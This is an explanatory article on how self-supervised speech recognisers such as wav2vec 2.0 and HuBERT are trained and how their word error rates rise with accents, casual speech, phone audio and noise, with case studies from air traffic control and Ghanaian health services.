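# How well self-supervised speech recognition copes with accents, slang and background noise

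## What self-supervised speech recognition is and how its errors are counted

Automatic speech recognition turns spoken language into text. It is used for phone dictation, video captions, meeting notes and customer support voice menus. For a long time, recognisers learned mainly from recordings paired with transcripts, which people usually had to write by hand. Self-supervised speech recognition reduces the need for these transcripts. A neural network first trains on large amounts of untranscribed audio by predicting parts of the signal that are hidden from it. It then trains on a much smaller set of transcribed audio to learn to output text. The best-known models of this kind are wav2vec 2.0 (2020) and HuBERT (2021), both from Facebook AI, now part of Meta.

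These models make very few errors when transcribing English that is read aloud clearly, but the same model can make more than ten times as many on casual telephone speech.

### From sound to text

The path from sound to text has three stages: pretraining, fine-tuning and decoding.

Self-supervised pretraining needs only audio. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained a network to fill gaps in recordings. The front of the network converts the waveform into short slices, each covering 25 milliseconds and starting 20 milliseconds after the one before. The training program hides about half of the slices, in runs that average 299 milliseconds, roughly the length of a short word. The rest of the network is a Transformer, which relates every position in a sequence to every other. For each hidden slice, it must pick the true content from 101 candidates, including 100 decoys from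 other hidden places in the same recording. Because the decoys come from the same speaker in the same room, the network cannot identify the right candidate by the sound of the voice alone.

The network rounds each candidate to one of a limited set of sound units, which it builds up during training. When Baevski and colleagues left out the rounding, the network picked the right candidate more often (78% of the time against 62%) but was slightly worse at recognising speech afterwards. They explain that unrounded candidates carry traces of the speaker and the background, which make the task easier to solve without learning much about speech.

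Later models kept the gap-filling but changed the target or the audio. In HuBERT, a clustering program first sorts the slices into groups that sound alike, and the network predicts the group number of each hidden slice. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) found in *HuBERT* that the grouping could be crude as long as it was consistent. They started with 100 groups, then regrouped the audio using the partly trained network's internal features and trained again. *WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps HuBERT's task but mixes noise or a second voice into some recordings, and the network must still predict the group numbers of the original speech. *XLS-R* (Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies the wav2vec 2.0 task to 128 languages at once.

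After pretraining, the network can distinguish many speech sounds but cannot output letters. To fine-tune it, engineers add a layer with one output per character and train most of the network further on transcribed speech. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT both use connectionist temporal classification (CTC) for this, which means nobody has to mark where each letter begins and ends in the recording. CTC gives each slice of audio a letter or a "blank", then merges repeated letters and drops the blanks, so "c c blank a a t" becomes "cat". A true double letter, as in "still", needs a blank between its two copies.

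*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) explains that CTC's weakness is that it chooses the letter for each slice independently of the letters it chooses for other slices. A CTC model therefore has little built-in knowledge of spelling or of which words go together. Decoding, the step that turns the slice-by-slice scores into a final transcript, can make up for this. The simplest decoder takes the most likely symbol at every slice. A more careful one keeps hundreds of candidate transcripts and adds two scores for each: one for how well it matches the audio, and one from a language model for how likely its word sequence is. The language model learns from text alone.

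### The ten-minute result

An experiment by Baevski and colleagues did much to make the method popular. They pretrained a model on 53,200 hours of audiobook recordings and fine-tuned it on ten minutes of transcribed speech (48 recordings of about 12.5 seconds each). Its word error rate was 8.2% on "test-other", the harder half of the standard English benchmark LibriSpeech, and 4.8% on the easier half. At the time, acceptable recognisers needed thousands of hours of transcribed speech, so people building products in languages with few transcripts could now manage with far less. Hsu and colleagues described the time it takes to collect labelled data as the real bottleneck in industry. HuBERT reduced the 8.2% error rate to 7.6% within a year, and to 6.8% with a model about three times as large.

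The ten-minute model relied heavily on the language model. Without it, the word error rate was 40.2% on the easier half and 38.7% on the harder one. Most of the mistakes were spellings by ear, such as "coud" for "could" and "stil" for "still". The network had the sounds roughly right, and the language model, trained on a large body of text assembled for the same benchmark, turned them into words. Models fine-tuned on more transcripts rely on it less. After fine-tuning on 960 hours, the word error rate on test-other was 4.5% without a language model and 3.3% with one.

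"Ten minutes" refers only to the transcribed speech. The untranscribed audio and the test recordings both came from audiobooks. A commercial product's training audio will rarely match the speech it has to transcribe this closely.

### Self-supervised, supervised and weakly supervised models

A fully supervised model learns from transcribed speech from the start. Baevski and colleagues trained their own architecture this way on LibriSpeech's 960 hours, and its word error rate on test-other was 4.6%, compared with 3.3% with pretraining. Both results used a language model.

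A weakly supervised model also learns from transcripts, but from a vast number of imperfect ones. The main example is OpenAI's Whisper, which Radford, Kim and colleagues describe in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). They collected 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet and filtered out the worst transcripts, including many that other recognisers had generated. People often mention Whisper alongside wav2vec 2.0, but it is not self-supervised, because it learns from transcripts rather than by predicting hidden parts of the audio. It also has a decoder that outputs finished text. Radford and colleagues regard the lack of an equally good decoder as a crucial weakness of self-supervised models, because each one needs fine-tuning before it can transcribe anything. Fine-tuning on a single dataset can teach a model that dataset's quirks.

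Self-training is a different method, despite the similar name. A model that has already learned from transcripts labels new audio, and a second model trains on those labels. Hsu and colleagues list systems that combine self-training with self-supervised pretraining. These systems had some of the best LibriSpeech scores in 2021.

Many current systems combine approaches in this way. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, which covers more than 1,600 languages, starts with wav2vec 2.0 pretraining at a far larger scale than the original. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) then fine-tuned the model on 120,710 hours of transcribed speech, which would once have been a huge supervised project by itself. They released some versions with a plain CTC output and others with a decoder of the type used in large language models, which learns during training which word sequences are likely.

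| Model | Untranscribed audio, hours | Transcribed audio, hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | up to 53,200 | from ten minutes to 960 | Baevski and colleagues |
| HuBERT | up to 60,000 | from ten minutes to 960 | Hsu and colleagues |
| WavLM | up to 94,000 | up to 960 | Chen and colleagues |
| XLS-R | 436,000 | from ten minutes to 543 | Babu and colleagues |
| Whisper | none | 680,000, imperfect | Radford and colleagues |
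| Omnilingual ASR | 4.3 million | 120,710 | Keren and colleagues |

Models with self-supervised roots no longer lead on English accuracy. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a public ranking that held 86 systems on 27 March 2026. Encoders of the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT type made up 19% of the open designs. The best of them, a version of Omnilingual ASR, ranked 53rd on short English recordings, with an average word error rate of 8.14%, against 5.42% for the top system. The 19% may undercount self-supervised models, because the ranking groups models by architecture and not by training history. Its most common encoder type is the Conformer, and Hsu and colleagues cite a Conformer pretrained without transcripts.

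### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the model's output with the reference transcript, the human transcript that serves as the answer key, and finds the smallest number of changes that separate the two. A change can be a substituted word (S), a deleted word (D) or an inserted word (I). With N words in the reference transcript,

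$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a caller says the ten-word sentence "please send the blue van to the north gate tonight", and the model outputs "please send the blue fan to north gate at tonight".

| Reference | please | send | the | blue | van | to | the | north | gate | – | tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | please | send | the | blue | fan | to | – | north | gate | at | tonight |
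| Error | | | | | S | | D | | | I | |

There is one substitution, one deletion and one insertion, so the WER is 3/10, or 30%. Comparing lengths would miss these errors because both versions have ten words.

WER can also exceed 100%. Each substitution or deletion accounts for one word of the reference transcript, so together they can't outnumber N, but the number of insertions is unlimited. If a speaker says "hang on" and the model outputs "hey gang one more", there are two substitutions and two insertions over two words, which gives a WER of 200%. In *ASR4REAL*, Riviere, Copet and Synnaeve (2021) ran a wav2vec 2.0 model on CORAAL, a collection of conversations with African American speakers, and the median speaker's WER was 109%. The same model's median on LibriSpeech test-other was about 5%. Switching off its language model, which was trained on audiobook text, lowered the CORAAL figure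 to 55.6%.

Before counting errors, the scoring program usually applies normalisation, a set of rules that remove differences in spelling, case and punctuation, so that "Set" and "set" match. The choice of rules can affect WER substantially. Radford and colleagues saw it drop by as much as half on several datasets after normalisation.

### Accent, dialect, slang and casual speech

People often use these words loosely, but they name different problems for a recogniser.

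An accent is a pattern of pronunciation tied to a region, a group or a first language. Two people reading the same sentence aloud can differ in accent even though their words and grammar are the same. Riviere and colleagues relied on this when they chose recordings of many speakers reading one text. A dialect also has its own grammar and vocabulary. For example, "I might could come" is a dialect construction used in the southern United States. A perfect transcript has to include "might could", to which a language model trained on standard English would assign a low probability.

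Slang consists of informal words and meanings used within a group, such as "sus" for "suspicious". Because slang is often new, the model may never have encountered a given word, and two careful human transcribers may spell it differently. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021), in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, say that new words such as "doomscrolling" are especially hard to test for because they change so fast.

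Casual speaking style concerns delivery, including fillers such as "uh", false starts, self-corrections, and words that run together, like "wanna" for "want to". A newsreader chatting with a friend may produce all of these without using slang or a non-standard accent.

Real recordings seldom isolate one of these problems. People speak casually at home, in cars and on the phone, where there are other voices and poor microphones, and they tend to use their dialect and slang in the same conversations. CORAAL combines dialect with conversation, and Riviere and colleagues also found much higher error rates for its working-class speakers, so a bad score there has several possible causes. Sometimes a dataset does allow a separation. AMI, a set of recorded meetings, includes audio both from the participants' headsets and from a single microphone at a distance. Radford and colleagues report 37.0%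 WER on the headset audio for a wav2vec 2.0 model and 67.6% on the distant microphone. Casual speech was already costly, and distance nearly doubled the error rate. (Noise here means the ordinary kind. Audio that an attacker has crafted to fool a recogniser is a security problem, with different causes and remedies.)

### LibriSpeech

Most of the low error rates quoted for self-supervised models come from LibriSpeech. It contains about 1,000 hours of read English from audiobooks recorded by LibriVox volunteers, according to OpenSLR, the archive that hosts it. Of these, 960 hours are for training. The two test sets, "clean" and "other", contain 5.4 and 5.1 hours.

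Panayotov, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Librispeech*, ran an older recogniser, trained on readings from the *Wall Street Journal*, over the whole collection and ranked the speakers by WER. They labelled the half with lower WER "clean" and the other half "other". On average, the clean set has better recordings and accents closer to US English, but some of its recordings still contain audible background noise, so the labels do not strictly separate quiet recordings from noisy ones. The speakers in the "other" set are also volunteers reading a book aloud.

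Machines make fewer errors than people on test-clean, which consists of audiobook recordings. Radford and colleagues cite a human error rate of 5.8% and a machine record of 1.4% from 2021. Aksënova and colleagues point out that few people need to transcribe audiobooks, since they are normally read from a written text.

A phone call made in the street is very different from a LibriSpeech recording. Telephone audio typically has half the sampling rate, and the caller is speaking spontaneously, perhaps in a dialect, with traffic and other voices nearby. Radford and colleagues tested a wav2vec 2.0 model without a language model on two collections of phone conversations, Switchboard and CallHome. Its word error rate was 2.7% on test-clean and 6.2% on test-other, but 28.3% on Switchboard and 34.8% on CallHome. Whisper also had an error rate of 2.7% on test-clean, but made about half as many errors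 as wav2vec 2.0 on the calls, with 13.8% on Switchboard and 17.6% on CallHome. The test-clean results alone would not have shown this difference.

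## How mismatch between training audio and real audio causes errors

The same wav2vec 2.0 model had a word error rate of 2.7% on clean audiobooks and 28.3% on Switchboard phone calls. Researchers use the term domain shift for a difference between the audio a model trained on and the audio it has to transcribe. A self-supervised model trains twice, on two collections of audio, and its decoder may add a language model trained on separate text. Any of these three datasets can differ from the speech in a real product. The errors depend on which one differs, because each stage of training has a different objective.

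### Pretraining in wav2vec 2.0

wav2vec 2.0 has a waveform encoder, a Transformer and a quantiser, which is the part that rounds each slice of audio to a sound unit.

The program first rescales the waveform to a standard mean and variance, which evens out loudness but leaves the ratio of speech to noise unchanged. The waveform then goes through an encoder with seven convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the signal. At 16,000 samples a second, the encoder produces one vector (a list of numbers), $z_t$, for each time step $t$ of 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds.

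The program then picks 6.5% of the time steps at random and masks ten steps starting from each. These runs can overlap. It replaces $z_t$ at every masked step with the same learned placeholder vector. When Baevski and colleagues masked single steps instead of runs, the task became trivial and the resulting models recognised speech poorly.

The Transformer produces a context vector $c_t$ for every step in this sequence, including the hidden ones. At a hidden step, $c_t$ can depend only on the surrounding sound, so it is in effect a prediction.

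The quantiser works on the original $z_t$, without gaps. It has two codebooks of 320 learned vectors each. For every step it picks one vector from each codebook, which allows 320 × 320 = 102,400 combinations, then joins the two vectors and applies a linear transformation to get the target $q_t$. Only the targets are quantised. When Baevski and colleagues also quantised the Transformer's input, the word error rate rose from 8.0% to 12.2%.

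Training then minimises the contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q} \in Q_t} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

Here $Q_t$ is the set of candidates for step $t$, which contains the true target $q_t$ and 100 decoys from the same recording, and $\tilde{q}$ stands for each candidate in turn. Sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The constant $\kappa$, set to 0.1, amplifies small differences in similarity.

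Suppose $c_t$ has a similarity of 0.8 with the true target and 0.2 with each decoy. The fraction is then $e^8/(e^8 + 100e^2)$, or about 0.80, and the loss is 0.22. If $c_t$ were equally similar to every candidate, the true one would have a probability of 1/101, and the loss would be 4.6.

A second term keeps the quantiser from relying on a few favourite units. The full loss is $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_m + \alpha\mathcal{L}_d$, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and

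$$\mathcal{L}_d = \frac{1}{640}\sum_{j=1}^{640} u_j \log u_j$$

where $j$ runs over all 640 entries of the two codebooks, and $u_j$ is the average probability, over a batch of recordings, that the quantiser picks entry $j$ from its codebook. This term is lowest when the quantiser uses all the entries equally often.

### HuBERT's cluster labels

HuBERT has almost the same architecture, but its targets are the group numbers that its clustering program assigns. In the first round, the program works from 39 numbers per slice, which summarise the spectrum and how it is changing. In the second round, it sorts the outputs of the first network's sixth Transformer layer into 500 groups. The network then minimises

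$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in H} \log p(k_t \mid \tilde{X}, t)$$

where $H$ is the set of hidden steps, $k_t$ is the group number of the slice at step $t$, and $\tilde{X}$ is the recording with its gaps. There are no decoys, since the network chooses among all the groups, and no diversity term. In *HuBERT*, Hsu and colleagues explain why the sum covers only the hidden steps. A network scored on the visible steps would mostly learn to imitate the clustering program. To fill gaps, it also has to learn which sounds tend to follow which.

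### Fine-tuning with CTC

Neither of these losses involves letters. Those arrive with CTC fine-tuning. HuBERT's output layer has 29 symbols: the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and the blank. A single blank can change the word:

| Slice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | After merging repeats | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | o | o | blank | f | blank | f | f | o, blank, f, blank, f | off |
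| Second output | o | o | blank | f | f | f | f | o, blank, f | of |

Because transcripts carry no timings, CTC adds up the probability of every slice-by-slice path that leads to the right text:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{a \in A(Y)} \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid X)$$

$X$ is the recording, $Y$ is the transcript, $T$ is the number of slices, $A(Y)$ is the set of paths that collapse to $Y$, and $a_t$ is the symbol at slice $t$ of path $a$. The loss is $-\log P(Y \mid X)$.

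If a recording has three slices and the transcript "at", five paths collapse to that transcript: "a a t", "a t t", "blank a t", "a blank t" and "a t blank". The network might give "a" probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 on the three slices, "t" probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, and the blank the rest. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.224, 0.168, 0.064, 0.168 and 0.021, which add up to a probability of 0.645 for "at". Training adjusts the network to raise that sum.

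Speakers from London and Leeds use different vowels in "bath", but the target letters are the same. Fine-tuning is therefore the first stage that trains the model to produce the same output for different pronunciations of a word, but only for pronunciations in the transcribed audio. For both models, engineers also leave the waveform encoder unchanged during fine-tuning, so its response to a microphone or a phone line comes entirely from pretraining.

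### Three places where mismatch enters

The network learns to represent the sounds and recording conditions in its pretraining audio, and the transcribed audio used for fine-tuning determines which of those sounds it learns to map to letters. The style of its output text depends on the fine-tuning transcripts and any language model used in decoding. Audiobook transcripts contain few fillers and little slang, so they give a model few examples of how to write either.

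When pretraining audio doesn't match the audio a model is later used on, the two usually differ in several ways at once. Phone calls, for example, differ from audiobooks in vocabulary, sentence structure, speakers and sound quality. Sanabria, Hsu and colleagues separated some of these differences in *Measuring the Impact of Domain Factors in Self-Supervised Pre-Training* (2022) by synthesising pretraining speech with one property changed at a time. They pretrained wav2vec 2.0 on each version, fine-tuned it on ten hours of real LibriSpeech and tested it on the harder LibriSpeech development set. In the runs below, the waveform encoder had already trained on real speech.

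| Change to the synthetic pretraining audio | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 35.5% | 36.5% |
| Text from phone calls instead of audiobooks | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| One speaker instead of 100 | 32.0% | 37.1% |
| Speech synthesised two words at a time, which breaks up the rhythm | 35.5% | 42.2% |
| Individual speech sounds in random order | 35.5% | 46.6% |

Scrambling the speech sounds had a large effect, while scrambling the grammar had almost none. The number of speakers mattered even more when the waveform encoder also had to learn from the synthetic audio. The word error rate then fell from 54.1% with one speaker to 40.9% with 50 and 39.3% with 100. These results suggest that a company collecting untranscribed audio should care more about the variety of voices and pronunciations than about the topics people discuss. Unfamiliar words are mainly a problem for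 fine-tuning and decoding.

The experiment is limited by its use of synthetic speech, which alone raised the error rate more than any of the changes in the table. Real LibriSpeech audio gave 19.8% in the same set-up. Sanabria and colleagues also left the effects of microphones and noise for later work.

### Why pretraining does not remove accent or noise

The target in the contrastive loss comes from the actual recording. If a speaker drops the "r" in "car", the correct target is the sound without the "r". The network can predict this target better if $c_t$ contains information about how the person speaks, so minimising the loss encourages the network to represent the accent. Nothing in the loss penalises different vectors for two pronunciations of the same word, because the words aren't labelled during pretraining. The quantiser has more than enough units to represent the pronunciations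 separately, since English has only about 40 distinct speech sounds and the diversity term favours spreading them over many units.

Noise works a little differently. A steady hum is present in the true target and in every decoy, so it does not help the network choose between them, but there is no penalty for keeping it either. A passing lorry changes from one slice to the next, and tracking it can help. Rounding the targets removes some of this detail without changing what the loss rewards. HuBERT's first cluster labels have the same weakness, since the spectrum of a slice depends on the accent and the microphone as well as on the speech sound. (WavLM's noise-aware pretraining is a partial answer.)

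Prabhu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Self-supervised Pre-training using Accent-Specific Codebooks*, write that models seldom work equally well across accents, even with self-supervised pretraining. They fine-tuned on 100 hours of Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers, covering five English accents, and tested on those five and nine others. A model without pretraining had word error rates of 14.0% on the five training accents and 23.7% on the other nine. With a HuBERT encoder pretrained on LibriSpeech and then on 620 hours of Common Voice, the rates were 6.3% and 13.1%. Pretraining greatly reduced errors in both groups, but the ratio of the second group's error rate to the first's rose from 1.7 to 2.1. Some of the gap between the groups may come from factors other than mismatch, such as worse recordings of the nine accents.

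### Where the network stores this information

Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) measured how strongly the output of each wav2vec 2.0 layer relates to known properties of speech in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*. The earliest layers resemble ordinary spectrum measurements, which include noise and the effects of the microphone. In the 12-layer model, information about individual speech sounds peaks around layers 6 and 7. In a 24-layer model pretrained on 60,000 hours of audio, word identity is strongest in layers 12 to 18 and word meaning in layers 14 to 16. Later layers become more like the input again, which makes sense for a network trained to match a hidden piece of sound.

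After fine-tuning on transcripts, the final few layers no longer become more similar to the input, and they carry more information about which word the speaker said. Pasad and colleagues used this finding to change the fine-tuning procedure, which lowered word error rates when transcripts were scarce. They used only LibriSpeech, so their results do not show how the layers respond to heavy noise or strong accents.

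The pattern also depends on the model. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022) found that the pretraining objective affects which layers hold the most information about speech sounds and words. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024), simple classifiers identified speech sounds well from the final layers of HuBERT and WavLM, but for wav2vec 2.0 they worked best on the late middle layers.

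The same classifiers identified speakers less accurately from the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 than from a network with random weights. So pretraining can make some irrelevant information harder to extract, even though the loss has no term for this. The same-speaker decoys probably don't explain the result, because the later layers of data2vec, a self-supervised model that uses no decoys, gave equally poor results. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022), a review of the field, lists the recording channel, language, speaker and sentiment among the things these representations may still encode.

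The most direct evidence on accent comes from *What Can an Accent Identifier Learn?* (Yang, Shekar and colleagues, 2023), which used recordings of 28 people with seven accents, one American and six from speakers of other first languages. A small classifier on top of the layers of a frozen, pretrained wav2vec 2.0 network identified new speakers' accents correctly 63.7% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. The pretrained network therefore retains information about accent in a form that a small classifier can use. When the network was fine-tuned to identify accents, the differences between accents were clearest in layer 9 of 12.

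Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of the network to transcribe speech, one on accented recordings and one on LibriSpeech. In the version trained on accented recordings, individual speech sounds no longer separated by accent when plotted. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed spelling, which gives differently accented sounds the same target. The word error rate on the accented test speakers was 3.94% for this version and 23.99% for the LibriSpeech version. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because the speakers in these collections all read from the same list of roughly 1,100 sentences. Most of the test sentences therefore also appeared in the training data, read by different speakers.

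### Robust wav2vec 2.0

Transcribed speech from the target domain helps, but it is expensive. In *Robust wav2vec 2.0*, Hsu, Sriram and colleagues (2021) studied how much untranscribed audio alone could help. They pretrained wav2vec 2.0 on each of the seven possible combinations of audiobooks, TED talks and phone calls. They then fine-tuned each version separately on ten hours of transcribed speech from each source, and tested all 21 models on those three sources and three others: newspaper readings, Common Voice and European Parliament speeches.

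Adding untranscribed audio from the target domain to the pretraining data lowered the word error rate in every comparison, even when the transcripts used for fine-tuning came from another domain. A model pretrained on audiobooks and fine-tuned on audiobook transcripts had a word error rate of 36.5% on phone calls. Adding phone calls to the pretraining audio, with the same transcripts for fine-tuning, lowered the rate to 16.1%.

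Because more audio generally helps, Hsu and colleagues also held the total at 450 hours and changed only the mix. When the model trained on audio from TED talks alone, plus audiobook transcripts, its word error rate on audiobooks was 16.1%. Replacing a quarter of the talks with audiobooks reduced the rate to 12.6%, and replacing all of them reduced it to 10.8%. The first 112 hours of matching audio accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement.

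A mismatch in sound quality seems to cause far more errors than a mismatch in wording. Pretraining on real phone calls instead of audiobooks nearly doubled the error rate on audiobooks, from 10.5% to 20.4%, when the transcripts came from audiobooks. When Sanabria and colleagues switched to phone-call text but kept the synthetic voice, the error rate rose by only 7% in relative terms.

Pretraining on more varied audio also reduced errors on sources that were absent from training. For models trained on audiobook transcripts, the average error rate across all six sources was 19.9% after pretraining on audiobooks alone and 14.7% after pretraining on all three sources. A model that used only phone calls in both stages did worst, with word error rates of 99.6% on TED talks and 94.4% on audiobooks. Phone audio lacks the higher frequencies, which may explain these errors, but the study did not test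 this.

### The 66% to 73% figure

The best-known result comes from a larger model, which Hsu and colleagues pretrained on about 60,000 hours of audiobooks, 2,300 hours of phone calls and 700 hours of Common Voice. They compared three systems on phone calls:

| Test set | Audiobook transcripts, no pretraining | Audiobook transcripts, pretraining that includes phone calls | Phone-call transcripts, same pretraining | Share of gap closed |
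|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-03 | 27.5% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 73.2% |
| Switchboard | 19.3% | 9.8% | 4.9% | 66.0% |
| CallHome | 26.4% | 14.6% | 9.9% | 71.5% |

For RT-03, a set of phone conversations, the share is (27.5 − 13.0) / (27.5 − 7.7), or 73.2%.

The baseline for the 66% to 73% was a supervised model from earlier work with no pretraining. The percentages therefore include the general benefit of pretraining on 60,000 hours of audiobooks and any difference between the two architectures, although people often cite them as the effect of untranscribed audio from the target domain.

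The smaller models allow a fairer calculation because they can be compared with and without the test source in pretraining, while the transcripts stay the same. For phone calls with audiobook transcripts, the error rate is 28.9% when pretraining uses only the other two sources and 16.9% when it uses all three. A model trained on matching transcripts, taken as the ideal, reaches 10.8%, so adding the phone audio closes 66% of the gap. Across the six pairings of test source and transcripts, the share ranges from 45% to 70%. The smallest gains are on TED talks, where the models were already doing well. The popular reading of the result is therefore roughly right for phone calls, though not for the reason usually given.

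### What a team with untranscribed customer audio can expect

A company with thousands of hours of customer calls but few transcripts is in the situation that Hsu and colleagues studied. It can take a public model, continue pretraining it on its own calls, and then fine-tune it on existing transcripts from elsewhere. In one comparison, on audiobooks, adding untranscribed audio from the target domain reduced errors more than adding transcripts from another domain. The error rate was 15.3% with 100 hours of TED transcripts and no audiobooks in pretraining, but 13.6% with only ten hours of TED transcripts and 960 hours of untranscribed audiobooks added to pretraining.

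The amount matters. Hsu and colleagues took a model pretrained on 450 hours of TED talks, continued its pretraining on different amounts of audiobook audio and fine-tuned it on TED transcripts:

| Audiobook audio added | WER on audiobooks |
|---|---|
| None | 23.1% |
| 10 minutes | 22.8% |
| 1 hour | 22.3% |
| 10 hours | 21.8% |
| 100 hours | 18.8% |
| 960 hours | 13.9% |

A team with ten hours of recordings would gain little from continued pretraining and should probably transcribe the recordings instead. With 100 hours or more, continued pretraining starts to help. It worked about as well as pretraining on both collections from the start, which gave 13.2% with 960 hours. The 100-hour run took 100,000 training steps. Baevski and colleagues needed 1.6 days on 64 graphics processors to train a model of this size for 400,000 steps, so 100,000 steps would take roughly ten hours on similar hardware.

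The team should also keep some audio that resembles its transcribed speech in the pretraining mix. In the 450-hour experiment with TED transcripts, pretraining on 75% audiobooks gave a lower error rate on audiobooks (14.2%) than pretraining on audiobooks alone (15.7%).

All these results used a language model built from text in the target domain, which a company without transcripts may lack. Even the large model made about 70% more errors on RT-03 when trained with audiobook transcripts than with phone-call transcripts. The team also still has to transcribe a test set of its own calls to check whether the adaptation worked.

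### Air traffic control

Radio calls between pilots and controllers are a hard test for self-supervised models because they are noisy, fast and heavily accented, and follow a fixed phraseology. Zuluaga-Gomez, Prasad and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Pre-trained Wav2Vec 2.0 Perform on Domain-Shifted ASR?*, fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 and XLS-R on such recordings, with signal-to-noise ratios mostly between 5 and 20 decibels. They report 20% to 40% fewer errors than their baseline, with less transcribed speech.

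The baseline was a strong one, a hybrid recogniser with separate models for sounds, pronunciations and word sequences. It had trained on 132 hours of transcribed air traffic speech. The results, all with a language model, show where the claim holds:

| Test set | Signal-to-noise ratio, dB | Hybrid, 132 hours | wav2vec 2.0, 32 hours | XLS-R, 132 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London approach | 20 or more | 7.7% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
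| Iceland en route | 15 to 20 | 12.5% | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| ATCO2, several airports | 10 to 15 | 24.7% | 31.2% | 19.8% |
| LiveATC, several airports | 5 to 15 | 35.8% | 34.5% | 24.9% |

The 32 hours of audio used to fine-tune wav2vec 2.0 came from London and Iceland. On test sets from those two places, it made 30% and 42% fewer errors than the hybrid system, with a quarter of the transcripts. On noisier recordings from other airports, the same model made 26% more errors than the hybrid system on ATCO2 and only slightly fewer on LiveATC. XLS-R made 20% and 30% fewer errors than the hybrid system on these noisier sets, but it was fine-tuned on the full 132 hours, as much as the hybrid system had, and is about ten times its size.

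Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on 132 hours of more varied transcribed audio instead of 32 hours. Without a language model, the error rate fell from 34.6% to 23.3% for unfamiliar airports (ATCO2) but rose from 6.8% to 9.3% for familiar ones (London).

A model fine-tuned on speech from one profession can still perform badly on other recordings from that profession. Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues fine-tuned the same wav2vec 2.0 model separately on 11 hours from each of two public collections of pilot and controller recordings, the American LDC-ATCC and UWB-ATCC. The model fine-tuned on LDC-ATCC had an error rate of 25.0% on that collection and 64.1% on UWB-ATCC. UWB-ATCC has the higher signal-to-noise ratio, so noise alone cannot explain the higher error rate. Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues point to differences between airports in accents, speaking rates, audio quality and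 local vocabulary.

Small amounts of matching speech greatly reduced errors. The error rate on London audio was 43.9% with about five minutes of transcribed London speech and 22.7% with 50 minutes. About eight hours were enough to beat the hybrid system. Still, none of the systems reached the error rate of under 5% that Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues say air traffic control requires.

### Bible readings and health advice in Ghana

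For many languages, the only large collection of transcribed speech is a recording of the Bible. Moore, Asare and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health*, tested how this affects a voice service that gives young people in Ghana advice on sexual and reproductive health. They ran one model each for Twi, Dagbani and Ewe on both Bible recordings and health speech, using greedy CTC decoding and no language model. All three models were based on w2v-BERT 2.0, a later self-supervised model related to wav2vec 2.0.

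| Language | WER on Bible speech | WER on health speech |
|---|---|---|
| Twi | 53.6% | 62.2% |
| Ewe | 60.8% | 64.0% |
| Dagbani | 74.6% | 56.4% |

Accuracy is lower on the health recordings than on Bible speech for Twi, as expected, but only slightly lower for Ewe, and it is higher for Dagbani. Moore and colleagues suggest that the Dagbani model suits the sound of the health recordings better. Each figure comes from only 50 recordings, so Ewe's three-point difference could easily be chance. The larger problem is that all three models get more than half the words wrong even on Bible speech.

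Moore and colleagues then fine-tuned a different multilingual recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, on about 90,000 Bible samples and tested it on separate health recordings. The word error rate fell from 109.3% to 64.8% for Ewe, from 106.6% to 95.1% for Twi and from 99.1% to 88.1% for Dagbani, so transcribed speech from the wrong domain still helped, but much more for Ewe than for the other two. They conclude that the main constraint is the shortage of checked transcripts from the health domain. That is plausible, given how much a few hours of matching speech helped with air traffic control, but they did not train on any health speech, so the study does not show how much it would help.

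## Accents

A recogniser has to map several pronunciations of a word to the same spelling, and it can fail on accents that are rare or missing in its training speech.

### How a changed sound becomes a wrong word

Vowels cause many of the errors that speech recognisers make with accents. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial recognisers on speakers from four ethnic groups in the American Pacific Northwest and looked for links between errors and eleven features of pronunciation. Vowel quality stood out, with errors such as "cot" for "caught".

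Speakers also drop, merge or replace consonants. Many speakers of African American English shorten groups of consonants at the end of a word, so "test" sounds like "tess". People whose first language doesn't distinguish "l" from "r" can pronounce "light" and "right" the same way. In West Yorkshire, many people drop the "h" in "haircut", and one recogniser transcribed "giving him an haircut" as "giving him an airport". Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, take this example from Harrington's earlier work and also cite a study of Newcastle English in which most errors came from pronunciation, mainly different vowels and the catch in the throat that replaces "t" in words like "water".

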